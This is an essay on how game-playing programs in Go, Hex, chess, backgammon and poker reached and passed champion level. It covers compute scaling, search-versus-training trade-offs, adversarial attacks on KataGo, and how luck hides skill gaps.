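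DeepMind rated AlphaGo at 2,181 with one GPU, 2,738 with two, 2,890 with eight and 3,168 with 280. More than half of the gain came from the second GPU, probably because one GPU could not keep up with the program's 40 simultaneous searches. Two GPUs were modest hardware in 2015, yet with them AlphaGo was already far ahead of Zen and Crazy Stone. The largest version of darkforest used 64 GPUs and still played at amateur level. Better networks and a better way of combining them with search must therefore account for much of AlphaGo's lead.

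AlphaGo gained 430 points when it went from two GPUs to 280, or about 200 points per tenfold increase in GPUs. Thompson, Ge and Manso found a similar gain for Go, 246 points per tenfold increase in compute, but their figure comes from many programs over the years rather than one.

Ravera's figures put four steps above 5 dan, each representing a 75 percent win rate over the one below, for a total of about 760 points. If programs had kept gaining 246 points per tenfold increase in compute, climbing those steps would have taken 1,250 times the compute. Brundage puts Lee Sedol at about 3500 on DeepMind's scale, at least 1,300 points above the older programs, and a gap of 1,300 points would have taken almost 200,000 times the compute. If the compute that a given budget buys grows 48 percent a year, the wait would have been between 18 and 31 years. The estimate depends heavily on the rating scale,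 but on either scale DeepMind's methods and spending replaced a long wait for cheaper hardware.

Brundage also expected hardware to close some of the remaining gap to Lee. He extended the trend from two seconds per move to about five minutes and found that thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo to Lee's level. DeepMind also improved the networks and hired Fan Hui to help, so it did not have to rely on thinking time alone. The results don't show how much thinking time, hardware and training each contributed to the match, but a well-funded team could get all three within five months, while an amateur programmer would have had none of them.

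### KataGo: strength bought by search

KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, shows how much less computation superhuman Go has come to need. It learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did, with changes that make training more efficient. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that after the equivalent of 513 days of training on one GPU, KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The strongest KataGo network at the time of their experiments had trained for more than 15,000 GPU days. KataGo thus passed the champion's level in the first 3 or 4 percent of its training and continued to improve for the rest.

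The same network can play at very different levels, depending on how many positions it examines before each move. With no search, it plays whatever move looks best to it at first sight. Wang and colleagues compare it at that setting to one of the top 100 players in Europe, which makes it a weak professional at best, though elsewhere they call it competitive with top professionals. They estimate that somewhat over a hundred playouts per move take it past every human, and that with 4,096 it is much stronger than any of them. (KataGo's playouts stop at the network's estimate and don't run to the end of the game.)

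Once the network is trained, the last steps to champion level therefore take about a hundred times as much compute per move. Deep Blue had to examine 200 million chess positions a second to win its match. KataGo can examine far fewer Go positions because it evaluates each one with a network trained for thousands of GPU days.

### Shin Jin-seo's match at two stones

In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. He had five hours per game plus a short overtime. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020, and had to move within 20 seconds. It could not compute during Shin's turns, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

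Shin's two-stone handicap gave him a lead of 18.5 points and an estimated 99 percent chance of winning before the first move. He still lost the first game, resigning at move 245. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), which draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that his winning chances began to slip after move 70 and were gone by move 102.

In the second game Shin chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that filled nearly a quarter of the board by move 53 and left KataGo less room to fight. A battle in the centre later cut his estimated chance of winning to 89 percent, but he won by 4.5 points after almost five hours. He won the third game by 11.5 points, again by avoiding fights and protecting his territory. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that KataGo had won overwhelmingly in earlier two-stone games against professionals, and that most people in the Go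 world had expected Shin to lose the match.

Modern Descartes puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,000 Elo points above any human. With a gap of 1,000 points, the weaker player wins about one in 300 even games, so only a handicap could make a match between Shin and KataGo competitive.

Three games still leave the size of the gap very uncertain. If Shin had only a one-in-four chance of winning each game at two stones, he would win at least two of three about 16 percent of the time. The margins reduce the uncertainty a little. KataGo made up more than its full 18.5-point deficit in the first game, 14 points of it in the second and 7 in the third. But Shin was willing to give up points for safety, so his winning margins probably understate how well he played.

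If two stones is about the right handicap, the gap is one and a half ranks on computer-go.info's scale, compared with four or five stones between a strong amateur and the champion. That is a small number of stones for a gap of perhaps 1,000 Elo points, because a stone is worth far more rating points near the top than among amateurs. The figure applies only to KataGo on this hardware at 20 seconds per move. KataGo would be stronger with more time, and nobody knows how many stones separate it from perfect play.

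### Weak programs that beat KataGo

Before Shin beat KataGo, other people had beaten it without any handicap by copying a trick that a much weaker program had discovered. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* was wrong to call Shin the first human to defeat it.

Wang and colleagues found the trick by training programs solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in those games. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's. The researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker began to win.

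The first attacker exploited the computer scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, when the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took only 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new attacker against the repaired version.

This attacker found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo does not detect that the group is in danger until it is too late. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search, and 95.7 percent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The original KataGo lost 72 percent of its games even when it examined ten million positions per move, a setting at which it normally plays far above any human's level. The attacker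 loses to amateurs, and its training took less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. No single ranking of skill, including Elo, can describe this circle, and a program's rating predicts its results only against opponents who play in the ordinary way. KataGo had not reached the strictest of the four milestones in 2023, which requires that a program stop losing matches to any human on even terms, because human experts could consistently beat it with the ring trick.

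Go also showed that a program can beat the champion without first losing its worst weaknesses. Go programs did so with a glaring weakness in positions that neither professional games nor self-play tended to reach. They were therefore strong enough on average to win a title years before there was any assurance about how they played at their worst. Chinook's team, by contrast, had to remove its program's worst weaknesses first, because Tinsley found so many of its errors.

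That assurance has proved much harder to get. KataGo's developers added games against the attack to its training, but Wang and colleagues could still beat the retrained program. In 2024 some of the same researchers tried three other defences: training on hand-made examples of the ring position, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new variations on the ring.

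## Hex: the whole ladder measured in one experiment

In chess and Go, computers got faster, methods improved and teams grew at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Nobody knows how far the best players are from perfect play, either. Researchers can avoid both problems by studying the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. One of them always succeeds, so draws don't narrow the rating gaps between strong players.

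Hex also works on a board of any size. A 3×3 board is trivial, and each extra row and column makes the game harder without changing the rules. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so researchers know the highest level of skill possible on those boards. The University of Alberta's Hex group, which developed MoHex, finished solving every 9×9 opening in April 2012. By March 2013 it had used its solver to show that opening in the centre wins on a 10×10 board.

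### One method at many budgets

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. They all learned by AlphaZero's method of self-play guided by search, but with different amounts of compute. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the programs during training and rated them by having them play about 700 million games. Jones set the rating of MoHex, which plays perfectly on these boards, at zero, so a program rated −500 is 500 points short of perfect play.

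Jones then looked at the best rating that any program reached with a given amount of training compute. With very little compute, programs play almost at random, and their ratings barely change as compute increases. After that, ratings rise by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, until the programs play as well as MoHex and their ratings level off.

The line does not flatten as it approaches perfect play. A program 1,000 points short of perfect play needs ten times the compute to halve the gap and another tenfold increase to close it. As in chess, the second increase is far larger in absolute terms.

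Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 multiplies it by about 118,000. If compute stays fixed, each step up leaves a program about 420 points further from perfect play. The pattern is regular enough that Jones could use results from small boards to predict those on larger ones.

Jones also noticed that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of their games, and suggested a simple model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent holds the highest number two thirds of the time, however many draws both have, so doubling compute gives the same advantage at every level. The fit is only approximate, because a slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute implies a win rate of 70 percent. A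 check for circular results, like those between KataGo and the programs trained to beat it, gave a slope of about 600, which implies 74 percent.

All these programs used a method that DeepMind had already published, so the experiment measures how much compute each step up the ladder requires, but not how many new ideas.

No people took part either, so the experiment doesn't show where on the line a strong amateur or a champion would be. If both are on the incline, each rating point between them takes the same multiple of compute as any other. If the best people are close to perfect play, as Marion Tinsley was in checkers, the line would go flat soon after programs passed them. People also usually play Hex on an 11×11 board or larger. Jones's rate implies that perfect play on 11×11 takes 49 times the compute of 9×9, but there is no perfect 11×11 program to test this against.

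Jones also left out the pie rule, which lets the second player swap sides after seeing the first move. Without it, the first player can force a win, so two perfect players would each win the games they start. A perfect program can outscore an opponent only by winning games that the opponent starts and then misplays. An opponent that wins 90 percent of the games it starts scores 45 percent overall, which puts it only 35 rating points behind. Eliminating the last few mistakes therefore raises a program's rating very little, much as in checkers.

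### Where the line holds and where it breaks

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran a similar experiment on two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. Neumann and Gros rated 1,326 programs for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago, and compared them with a perfect Connect Four player and a nearly perfect Pentago player. In both games, ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, all the way to the level of optimal play.

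The slope was about 220 points per tenfold increase in both games, less than half the slope in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why. The games differ, and so do the networks. Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros only made theirs wider.

Programs trained the same way might get misleading ratings if they play only each other. To check this, Neumann and Gros also rated their Connect Four programs using only games against a perfect solver and weakened versions of it. Ratings rose with network size at almost the same rate as before.

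The straight line describes the best program at each level of compute, and no single training run follows it. Neumann and Gros found that the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train a larger network and stop long before it has finished improving. For each tenfold increase in compute, the best network size rose about fourfold. A team that kept training the same network would see its progress slow, and might wrongly conclude that the game gets harder near the top. By this rule, DeepMind's networks for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. The rule may not apply to them, though, because Go and chess are much larger games and DeepMind used a different type of network.

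In some games, the trend breaks down well before programs reach the best possible play. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained programs on checkers and on Oware, a game in which players sow and capture seeds. Ratings rose with network size up to a point, then fell as networks grew larger. Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so there was still room to improve.

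Their explanation is that both games remove pieces from the board, so games that begin differently often end in the same few nearly empty positions. These positions are therefore among the most common in the training data, and networks learn common positions first. The largest Oware networks judged late positions better than small networks did but openings worse, and during training they learned the openings and then partly forgot them. Better judgment of late positions doesn't make up for this, because a short search can find the right move in most endings anyway.

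The explanation is incomplete. Removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem in Oware, and the evidence from checkers is less clear. Chess and Go games don't converge on a few endings, so the problem may not arise there. But a team that ran into it would find the next steps much harder than the previous ones, and a larger network would make its program worse until the team changed the training.

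In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) later tested the pattern in two single-player video games, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival and exploration game Craftax. They had pairs of programs play the same levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. Ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in training compute.

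Zheng and colleagues also checked whether a line fitted to small training runs predicts larger ones. At ten times the compute of the largest fitted run, the predictions were off by 41 points in one game and 45 in the other. At a hundred times the compute, both programs fell about 80 points short, roughly a sixth of the predicted gain. The Craftax program scored only 54 percent on the benchmark, so it still had plenty of room to improve. The shortfall could mean that progress was starting to slow, but they tested only one configuration per game at that scale and extrapolated its settings from smaller runs.

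When Zheng and colleagues used the programs' average scores in these games instead of Elo ratings, the predictions were much worse. Even with Elo ratings, they doubt that one law fits every game. In Craftax, a smaller network overtook a larger one for part of the range and then fell behind again. They think this happened because the programs gave up fighting enemies, a skill they had already learned, to learn how to enter a dungeon.

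### Trading training against search

Jones also varied how much the programs searched when choosing a move. A program with ten times the training compute could reach the same strength with about 15 times less search. Equivalently, ten times the search made up for about seven times less training. This fits a rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which is based partly on Jones's result: ten times the compute in use often has the same effect as 3 to 10 times the compute in training. But according to Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, the ratio varies with the technique and the task.

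A team trains a program once, but the program has to search at every move. A team that wants to beat the champion in a single match can get the last few hundred points from a great deal of search, as IBM did with Deep Blue. If millions of people will use the program, more training is the better choice.

A larger network also leaves less time for search. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros gave each program the same compute per move, so larger networks examined fewer positions. Strength rose with network size at first, but the largest networks did not follow this trend. When all the programs had more compute per move, the trend continued to larger network sizes.

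A recent chess project gives a rough idea of where human players would be on such a curve. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a program from random play in two and a half days on a computer with eight consumer graphics cards, rented for $43. Braun then rated it against Stockfish 13 at several search limits. A search in the table is the same as one KataGo playout.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
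|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

These ratings come from games against an engine and are only loosely comparable with human ratings. At face value, the whole final stretch lies between playing the network's first choice and searching 1,000 times per move. Longer searches bring smaller gains, probably in part because of draws, which made up 56 of the 100 games in the last row. The two longest searches also examined several positions at once, which is faster but can make the search less effective.

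Braun's results suggest that search can replace only some of what a larger network provides. Braun trained a network about one thirteenth the size of the full one on positions from the main program's self-play. With 100,000 searches per move, the small network reached 2,873, slightly below what the full network reached with 1,000, even though it did about seven times as much arithmetic per move. This does not contradict Jones, who compared programs with different amounts of training.

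Braun found that the program's strength levelled off, so further training might add only tens of points. A larger network grown from the program's network caught up with it but did not clearly pass it. The program was still about 400 points below the top of the Stockfish 13 scale, and Braun expects that closing this gap would require changing the training recipe.

### Rating points, strength and win rates

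Jones's straight line seems to settle whether the last steps are harder, but it is straight only when strength is measured in Elo points. One can also define a player's strength as

S = 10^(Elo/400).

A player with strength S₁ has an expected score of S₁/(S₁ + S₂) against a player with strength S₂. Fogelson and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which each player holds a number of tickets equal to their strength and a single draw decides the winner. A player 400 Elo points ahead has ten times as many tickets as their opponent.

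If the Elo rating rises by b points for each tenfold increase in compute C, then strength S follows a power law and is proportional to C^(b/400). Doubling compute therefore multiplies strength by 2^(b/400). For Hex, this factor is 2^1.25, or about 2.38, so the program with twice the compute wins 2.38/3.38 of its games, or 70 percent. The table gives the same calculation for the other games, including the historical slope for chess, where compute means positions examined per second.

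| Game | Elo per tenfold compute | Exponent | Expected score with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Chess, 1957 to 2019 | 242 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 60% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |

On this scale, the second half of a champion's strength takes less compute than the first half in Hex, but more in chess. Suppose a champion is 880 Elo points above a strong amateur, as in chess. The champion then has about 158 times the amateur's strength, and a program gains the second half of the champion's strength in the last 120 points. Those points take 43 percent of all the compute that a champion-level program uses at the rate for Hex, and 68 percent at the rate for chess. Measured in Elo, they are only 14 percent of the distance from strong amateur to champion, so by that measure they take a disproportionate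 share of the compute in both games.

An exponent above or below 1 has no special meaning, because the exponent also depends on the length of a contest. In the deca-chess example, a gap of 70 points in single games became about 175 in ten-game contests. Measuring chess in ten-game contests would raise the exponent from 0.6 to about 1.5 for closely matched programs. The last half of the champion's strength would then seem to take little compute, even though the programs and the compute they used were the same.

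Win rate is a third scale. As compute grows, a program's win rate against a given champion hardly moves at first, climbs quickly around 50 percent, and then levels off near 100 percent. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 34 times the compute at the Hex rate and about 1,400 times at the chess rate. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the right scale depends on what people want from the program. Win rates against people can't exceed 100 percent, so a program with little compute eventually does about as well as one with much more, and they point out that any budget smartphone can now beat a world chess champion. In a game without draws where perfect play is out of reach, strength has no such limit, so a developer that keeps increasing its compute faster than its rivals can stay ahead of them indefinitely.

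## Backgammon and poker: when luck hides the gap

A chess champion beats a strong amateur almost every time. In backgammon and poker the amateur wins quite often, because dice and cards can outweigh skill in the short run. Measured by win rate, these games therefore seem to have few levels of skill. Cauwet and colleagues count at least 40 levels in Go but only one or two in poker. The decisions of good and bad players may still differ as much as in other games, but the difference takes many more games to show. A match against the champion may therefore not show whether a program is equally good or still much weaker.

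### How many hands reveal an edge

Poker players measure their win rates in big blinds per hundred hands. The big blind is a fixed bet that one player must make at the start of each hand. If the big blind is 100 chips, a player who wins 1,000 chips over 100 hands has won 10 big blinds per hundred.

In no-limit poker, where players can bet everything in front of them, one hand can cost 200 big blinds. The margin and significance level of a long match in 2017, described below, imply that the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds. A steady edge grows in proportion to the number of hands, but luck grows only with its square root. If s is the standard deviation per hand and e is the edge per hand, the edge reaches the usual 95 percent threshold for statistical significance after

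n = (1.96 × s / e)² hands.

For an edge of 10 big blinds per hundred hands, e is 0.1 and n is about 75,000. An edge of 5 takes 300,000 hands, and an edge of 1 takes 7.5 million. With these numbers of hands, the better player has only a 50 percent chance of passing the threshold, because the actual result is as likely to fall below the true edge as above it. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about twice as many hands.

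The table shows what an edge of 10 big blinds per hundred is worth in contests of different lengths.

| Hands played | Chance that the better player is ahead | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 59% | 63 |
| 10,000 | 76% | 203 |
| 100,000 | 99% | about 770 |

This is the deca-chess effect on a larger scale. Poker's one or two levels depend as much on the length of the contest as on the players' skill.

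### BKG 9.8 and the champion's dice

Backgammon is a race in which two players each move 15 pieces around a board according to dice rolls. A piece that lands on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start. A win is worth one point, two if the loser hasn't taken any pieces off the board, or in rare cases three. Either player can offer to double the stake, and the opponent must accept or give up the game.

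In July 1979 Hans Berliner's program BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa, who had just become world champion, by 7 points to 1 in Monte Carlo. It was the first program to beat a reigning world champion at a board or card game, 18 years before Deep Blue's match win. Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had switched from chess to backgammon to study evaluation without search. The dice can fall in 21 ways and a player can use each roll in about 20 ways, so each turn of look-ahead multiplies the work by about 400. BKG scored the position after each legal move, without looking any further ahead, using a formula whose weights changed gradually over the course of the game. Earlier versions had switched abruptly between formulas for different phases and made serious mistakes near the boundaries.

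Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, wrote that Villa was certainly the better player. The program had better dice, and it made at least eight doubtful or plainly bad moves, most of them where they could do little harm. Berliner told a reporter, "There's no denying there is an element of luck," according to Bishop's *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ*.

The match lasted only five games. Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would win a 7-point match against a world-class player about a third of the time. A player as good as Villa would beat him half the time, so BKG's win was only one and a half times as likely if it was Villa's equal as if it was a good intermediate player. Berliner's *Computer Backgammon* (1980) records that the former champion Paul Magriel, who had helped with the program, had put its chances at 35 to 40 percent.

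Berliner learned more by giving BKG the 80 positions in which Villa had a real choice. The program chose Villa's move in 51 of them, a clearly better move in one and a clearly worse move in seven. Berliner did not think he was a good enough player to judge the other 21. Dice have far less influence on this comparison than on the score.

### TD-Gammon learns from its own games

In the late 1980s Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network called Neurogammon on the games of expert players. It played at a strong intermediate level and won a computer tournament in 1989. His next program, TD-Gammon, learned by self-play. After each move, it adjusted the network to bring its previous estimate of the likely result closer to its new one. At the end of the game, it used the actual result in place of a new estimate. Over many games, information about which positions win spread backwards from the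 last moves to the opening.

Luck made progress in backgammon hard to measure, but it probably made the game easier to learn. Tesauro points out in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that the dice led the program into a wide variety of positions. Without them, a self-play program may see only a narrow range of positions and learn a terrible strategy that works when it plays itself. The dice also helped games end even when both sides moved at random.

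Tesauro gave the first version only the rules and the position of the pieces, and after 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon. He then added the features that human experts look for, such as the strength of a blockade. The table shows the improved versions' results against top players.

| Version | Training games | Search depth (plies) | Games against top players | Net result | Points per game |
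|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | 1 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | 2 | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 (1993) | 1.5 million | 2 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 3.1 (1998) | over 6 million | 3 | 100 | −8 | −0.08 |

The samples in the first three rows are too small to establish the steady progress they appear to show. Even if every game were worth exactly one point, the margin of error over 51 games would be 0.27 points per game, and doubled stakes make it wider. None of these results differs significantly from zero or from the others.

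Tesauro and the backgammon experts therefore relied on rollouts. A rollout estimates a position's "equity", the expected number of points from it, by playing the position to the end many times with different dice (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996, *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*). To check a decision, one rolls out the position after each possible move and sees how much equity the chosen move gave up. GNU Backgammon's *Luck analysis* similarly compares the equity after a roll with the average over all rolls, and labels the roll "very lucky" if its equity exceeds that average by more than 0.6 points.

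The former champion Bill Robertie beat version 2.1 by one point over 40 games, but rollouts showed that his moves and doubling decisions gave up about 0.27 points per game, against 0.18 for the program. In 1998 Malcolm Davis, then world champion, beat the program by eight points over 100 games. Davis's moves gave up 0.18 points per game and the program's only 0.05, but one terrible doubling decision by the program probably lost it the match.

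TD-Gammon's play was assessed with its own rollouts, so errors in how it evaluated positions might go unnoticed. Tesauro replies that experts had done many rollouts with a weaker program over the previous few years, and had come to trust them for choosing moves in most ordinary positions, though less for doubling decisions. They trusted TD-Gammon's rollouts almost always, for both. The rollouts also changed how experts opened the game. For about 30 years, experts had played a risky move on certain opening rolls, but TD-Gammon's rollouts favored a safer one. Players won tournaments with the safer move, and it soon replaced the old one almost completely.

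TD-Gammon's remaining weaknesses were in the endgame and in doubling, which it had not practiced in training. Version 3.0 looked one move further ahead than version 2.1, and Tesauro estimated that this gained it 0.07 to 0.08 points per game. By the time of Tesauro's *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), TD-Gammon with shallow look-ahead was stronger than the best human players, and at least two similar programs appeared to be as well.

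Robertie roughly estimated that, against world-class players, most commercial programs lost well over one point per game, BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4, TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 0.2 to 0.25, and version 2.1 lost only a few hundredths. Berliner started in 1974 and took five years to reach BKG's level. Programs needed another 14 years to close the remaining third of a point, but they made little or no progress in the first ten. Once Tesauro switched to self-play, his program went from intermediate level to near equality with Robertie within about four years.

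TD-Gammon's training also took longest at the higher levels of play. The program played better than a typical human beginner after a few thousand games, but it needed 1.5 million to come close to the best players. As with AlphaGo Zero, this counts against the claim that reaching beginner level is most of the work.

### Poker against professionals

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and all players share five others, which appear face up in stages between four rounds of betting. The two-player game has about 10¹³ decision points in its limit form, where all bets have a fixed size, and about 10¹⁶¹ in its no-limit form.

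Programs first played well-publicized matches against professionals at limit hold'em. In 2007 Polaris, from the University of Alberta, played four matches of 500 hands, winning one, tying one and losing two. The next year a newer version won three matches, lost two and tied one. The organizers reduced luck by dealing the same cards twice with the sides reversed. Even so, ignoring ties, a program as good as its opponents would do at least as well as the 2008 version half the time, and at least as badly as the 2007 version half the time, so the results are weak evidence that Polaris had improved, let alone that it had become better than the professionals.

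The first such match at no-limit took place in Pittsburgh in April and May 2015. Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico played 20,000 hands against each of four top specialists, again with mirrored cards. It lost 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per hundred hands, a result that was statistically significant at the 90 percent level but not at the 95 percent level. The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called this a "statistical tie". *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015), written by one of Claudico's own developers, called it a fairly decisive win for the humans.

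Ganzfried's description is better, because missing the 95 percent threshold does not show that the two sides were equal. The data fit anything from a tiny edge for Claudico to a loss of 19 big blinds per hundred hands. Doug Polk, often ranked first in the world, thought Claudico was good but not among the best. The gap was not large by professional standards, though. Polk had once beaten another leading specialist by 24.67 big blinds per hundred over 15,000 hands, although luck alone can easily produce a difference of 20 in a match that short.

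In January 2017, a new Carnegie Mellon program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands of poker against four top-ten specialists over 20 days. The university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that it won $1,766,250 in chips, or 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus* (2017) reports that the win was significant at the 99.98 percent level and that the program beat each player individually.

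| Program | Hands | Result for the program (big blinds per 100 hands) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | −9.2 | −19 to +0.5 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | +14.7 | +7 to +23 |

The ranges use the standard deviation of 14 big blinds per hand. They don't overlap, so the improvement was real, even though only two of the professionals played in both matches. Programs went from losing to the best players to clearly beating them in about 20 months.

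### What changed between Claudico and Libratus

Claudico's developers replaced no-limit hold'em with a much smaller game, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes, and had the computer play it against itself. After each simulated hand, the computer calculated how much better each alternative action would have done, called its regret, and chose actions with high regret more often in later hands. The average of its strategies over many hands approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

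When an opponent bet an amount that the smaller game didn't include, Claudico rounded it to a nearby size, with some randomness. If someone bet 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest options were no bet and a quarter of the pot, it treated the bet as no bet one time in six. Its figure for the size of the pot could then be far off. In one hand it folded after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, because its strategy assumed it had put in about 7,000. Calling required only about a 25 percent chance of winning, and Claudico had a 33 percent chance against its opponent's actual hand. Polk considered this the program's biggest weakness.

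Claudico could correct the pot size only in the last betting round, where it calculated a new strategy during play. Polk thought it played that round best. The team's next step was to calculate new strategies earlier in the hand as well. According to Communications of the ACM, the team scrapped Claudico and started again.

Recalculating part of a poker hand is harder than searching from a chess position. Ganzfried illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. If a program assumes that its opponent chooses each option a third of the time, every reply does equally well, so it may settle on always playing rock. An opponent who notices will always play paper. Claudico similarly assumed that its opponent was following the strategy calculated in advance.

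*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes how Libratus avoided this. From the third betting round at the latest, it solved a more detailed version of the rest of the hand. For each pair of private cards the opponent might hold, the calculation let the opponent either play on or take the amount those cards were worth under the original strategy, so the new strategy had to hold up against every possible hand. Each time the opponent bet in these later rounds, Libratus solved the rest again using the exact amount instead of rounding it. Two private cards make only 1,326 possible hands, few enough to consider individually, whereas Stratego has far more hidden information.

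Libratus still rounded bets in the first two rounds, and the professionals looked for sizes that it handled badly. Each night the program calculated proper replies to bet sizes that they had used often and that were far from any it already covered, so a weakness they found one day could be gone the next.

More compute helped too. Claudico's main calculation ran for several months on 961 processor cores, which is about 700,000 core hours a month. Libratus used about 6 million core hours for its original strategy, 3 million for solving hands during play and 3 million for the nightly repairs. That total of 12 million is roughly four to six times what Claudico used, if "several months" means three or four. The team used another 13 million core hours for experiments and evaluation. A method of skipping unpromising actions also made Libratus's main calculation three times as fast. An increase of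 this size seems too small to explain the change of 24 big blinds per hundred hands by itself, especially since the new calculations removed the weakness that Polk had identified.

### Exploitability as a second measure

In a two-player game like poker, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average over both seats, whatever the opponent does. Researchers can therefore measure progress without human opponents by calculating a strategy's exploitability, which is how much more it would lose than an equilibrium strategy if each faced the opponent that best counters it. A program with zero exploitability plays perfectly in the sense that nobody can beat it in the long run, though it may win less from weak players than someone who targets their mistakes.

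In 2015, researchers at Alberta computed a limit hold'em strategy with exploitability close to zero. Even a perfect opponent would win less than 0.1 big blinds per hundred hands against it, so the game is solved for practical purposes. This came seven years after Polaris's winning match, while the proof for checkers came thirteen years after Chinook's title.

Calculating a strategy's exact exploitability in no-limit poker is infeasible, but researchers can find a lower bound by giving a program the strategy and having it search for profitable replies. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports such tests on Hyperborean, a strong program from 2014 that, like Claudico, relied on a simplified version of the game. A player who folds every hand loses 75 big blinds per hundred hands, while Hyperborean lost between 72 and 468, depending on which actions the attacking program considered.

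Exploitability, or how much a program can lose to an opponent who knows its strategy, was a poor guide to results against professionals. Claudico lost only 9 big blinds per hundred hands to some of the best players in the world, although programs of its kind could lose many times that to an opponent who knew their strategy. The professionals had to find its weaknesses by trial and error over 20,000 hands each. KataGo's losses to much weaker attackers showed a similar gap between how well a program usually plays and how badly it can lose.

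Lower exploitability did not always make a program stronger in practice. Methods for recalculating a strategy without making it more exploitable had existed for about three years before Libratus, but programs that used them lost to programs with riskier methods because they guarded too much against hands that no sensible opponent would still hold. Brown and Sandholm loosened the guarantee by using realistic estimates of what each hand was worth instead of upper limits. If those estimates are off by at most Δ, exploitability is at most 2Δ above the best that recalculation could achieve. Brown and Sandholm's *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) also reports tests in which solving again after each unexpected bet led to much lower exploitability than rounding the bet. In Libratus, exploitability and playing strength improved together.

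### Six players at a much lower cost

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose, because two opponents' choices can combine to hurt a third player who has made no mistake. Brown and Sandholm therefore had to judge Pluribus by its results at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. It played 10,000 hands, each against five professionals, and won about 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 2.5. A result that good would happen by luck less than 3 percent of the time.

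The small number of hands was informative only because the researchers subtracted an estimate of the luck in each one, much as GNU Backgammon does with dice. Without this correction, a standard deviation of 14 big blinds per hand would have given a standard error of 14 instead of 2.5. The evidence is still weaker than for Libratus, whose win was almost certainly not luck.

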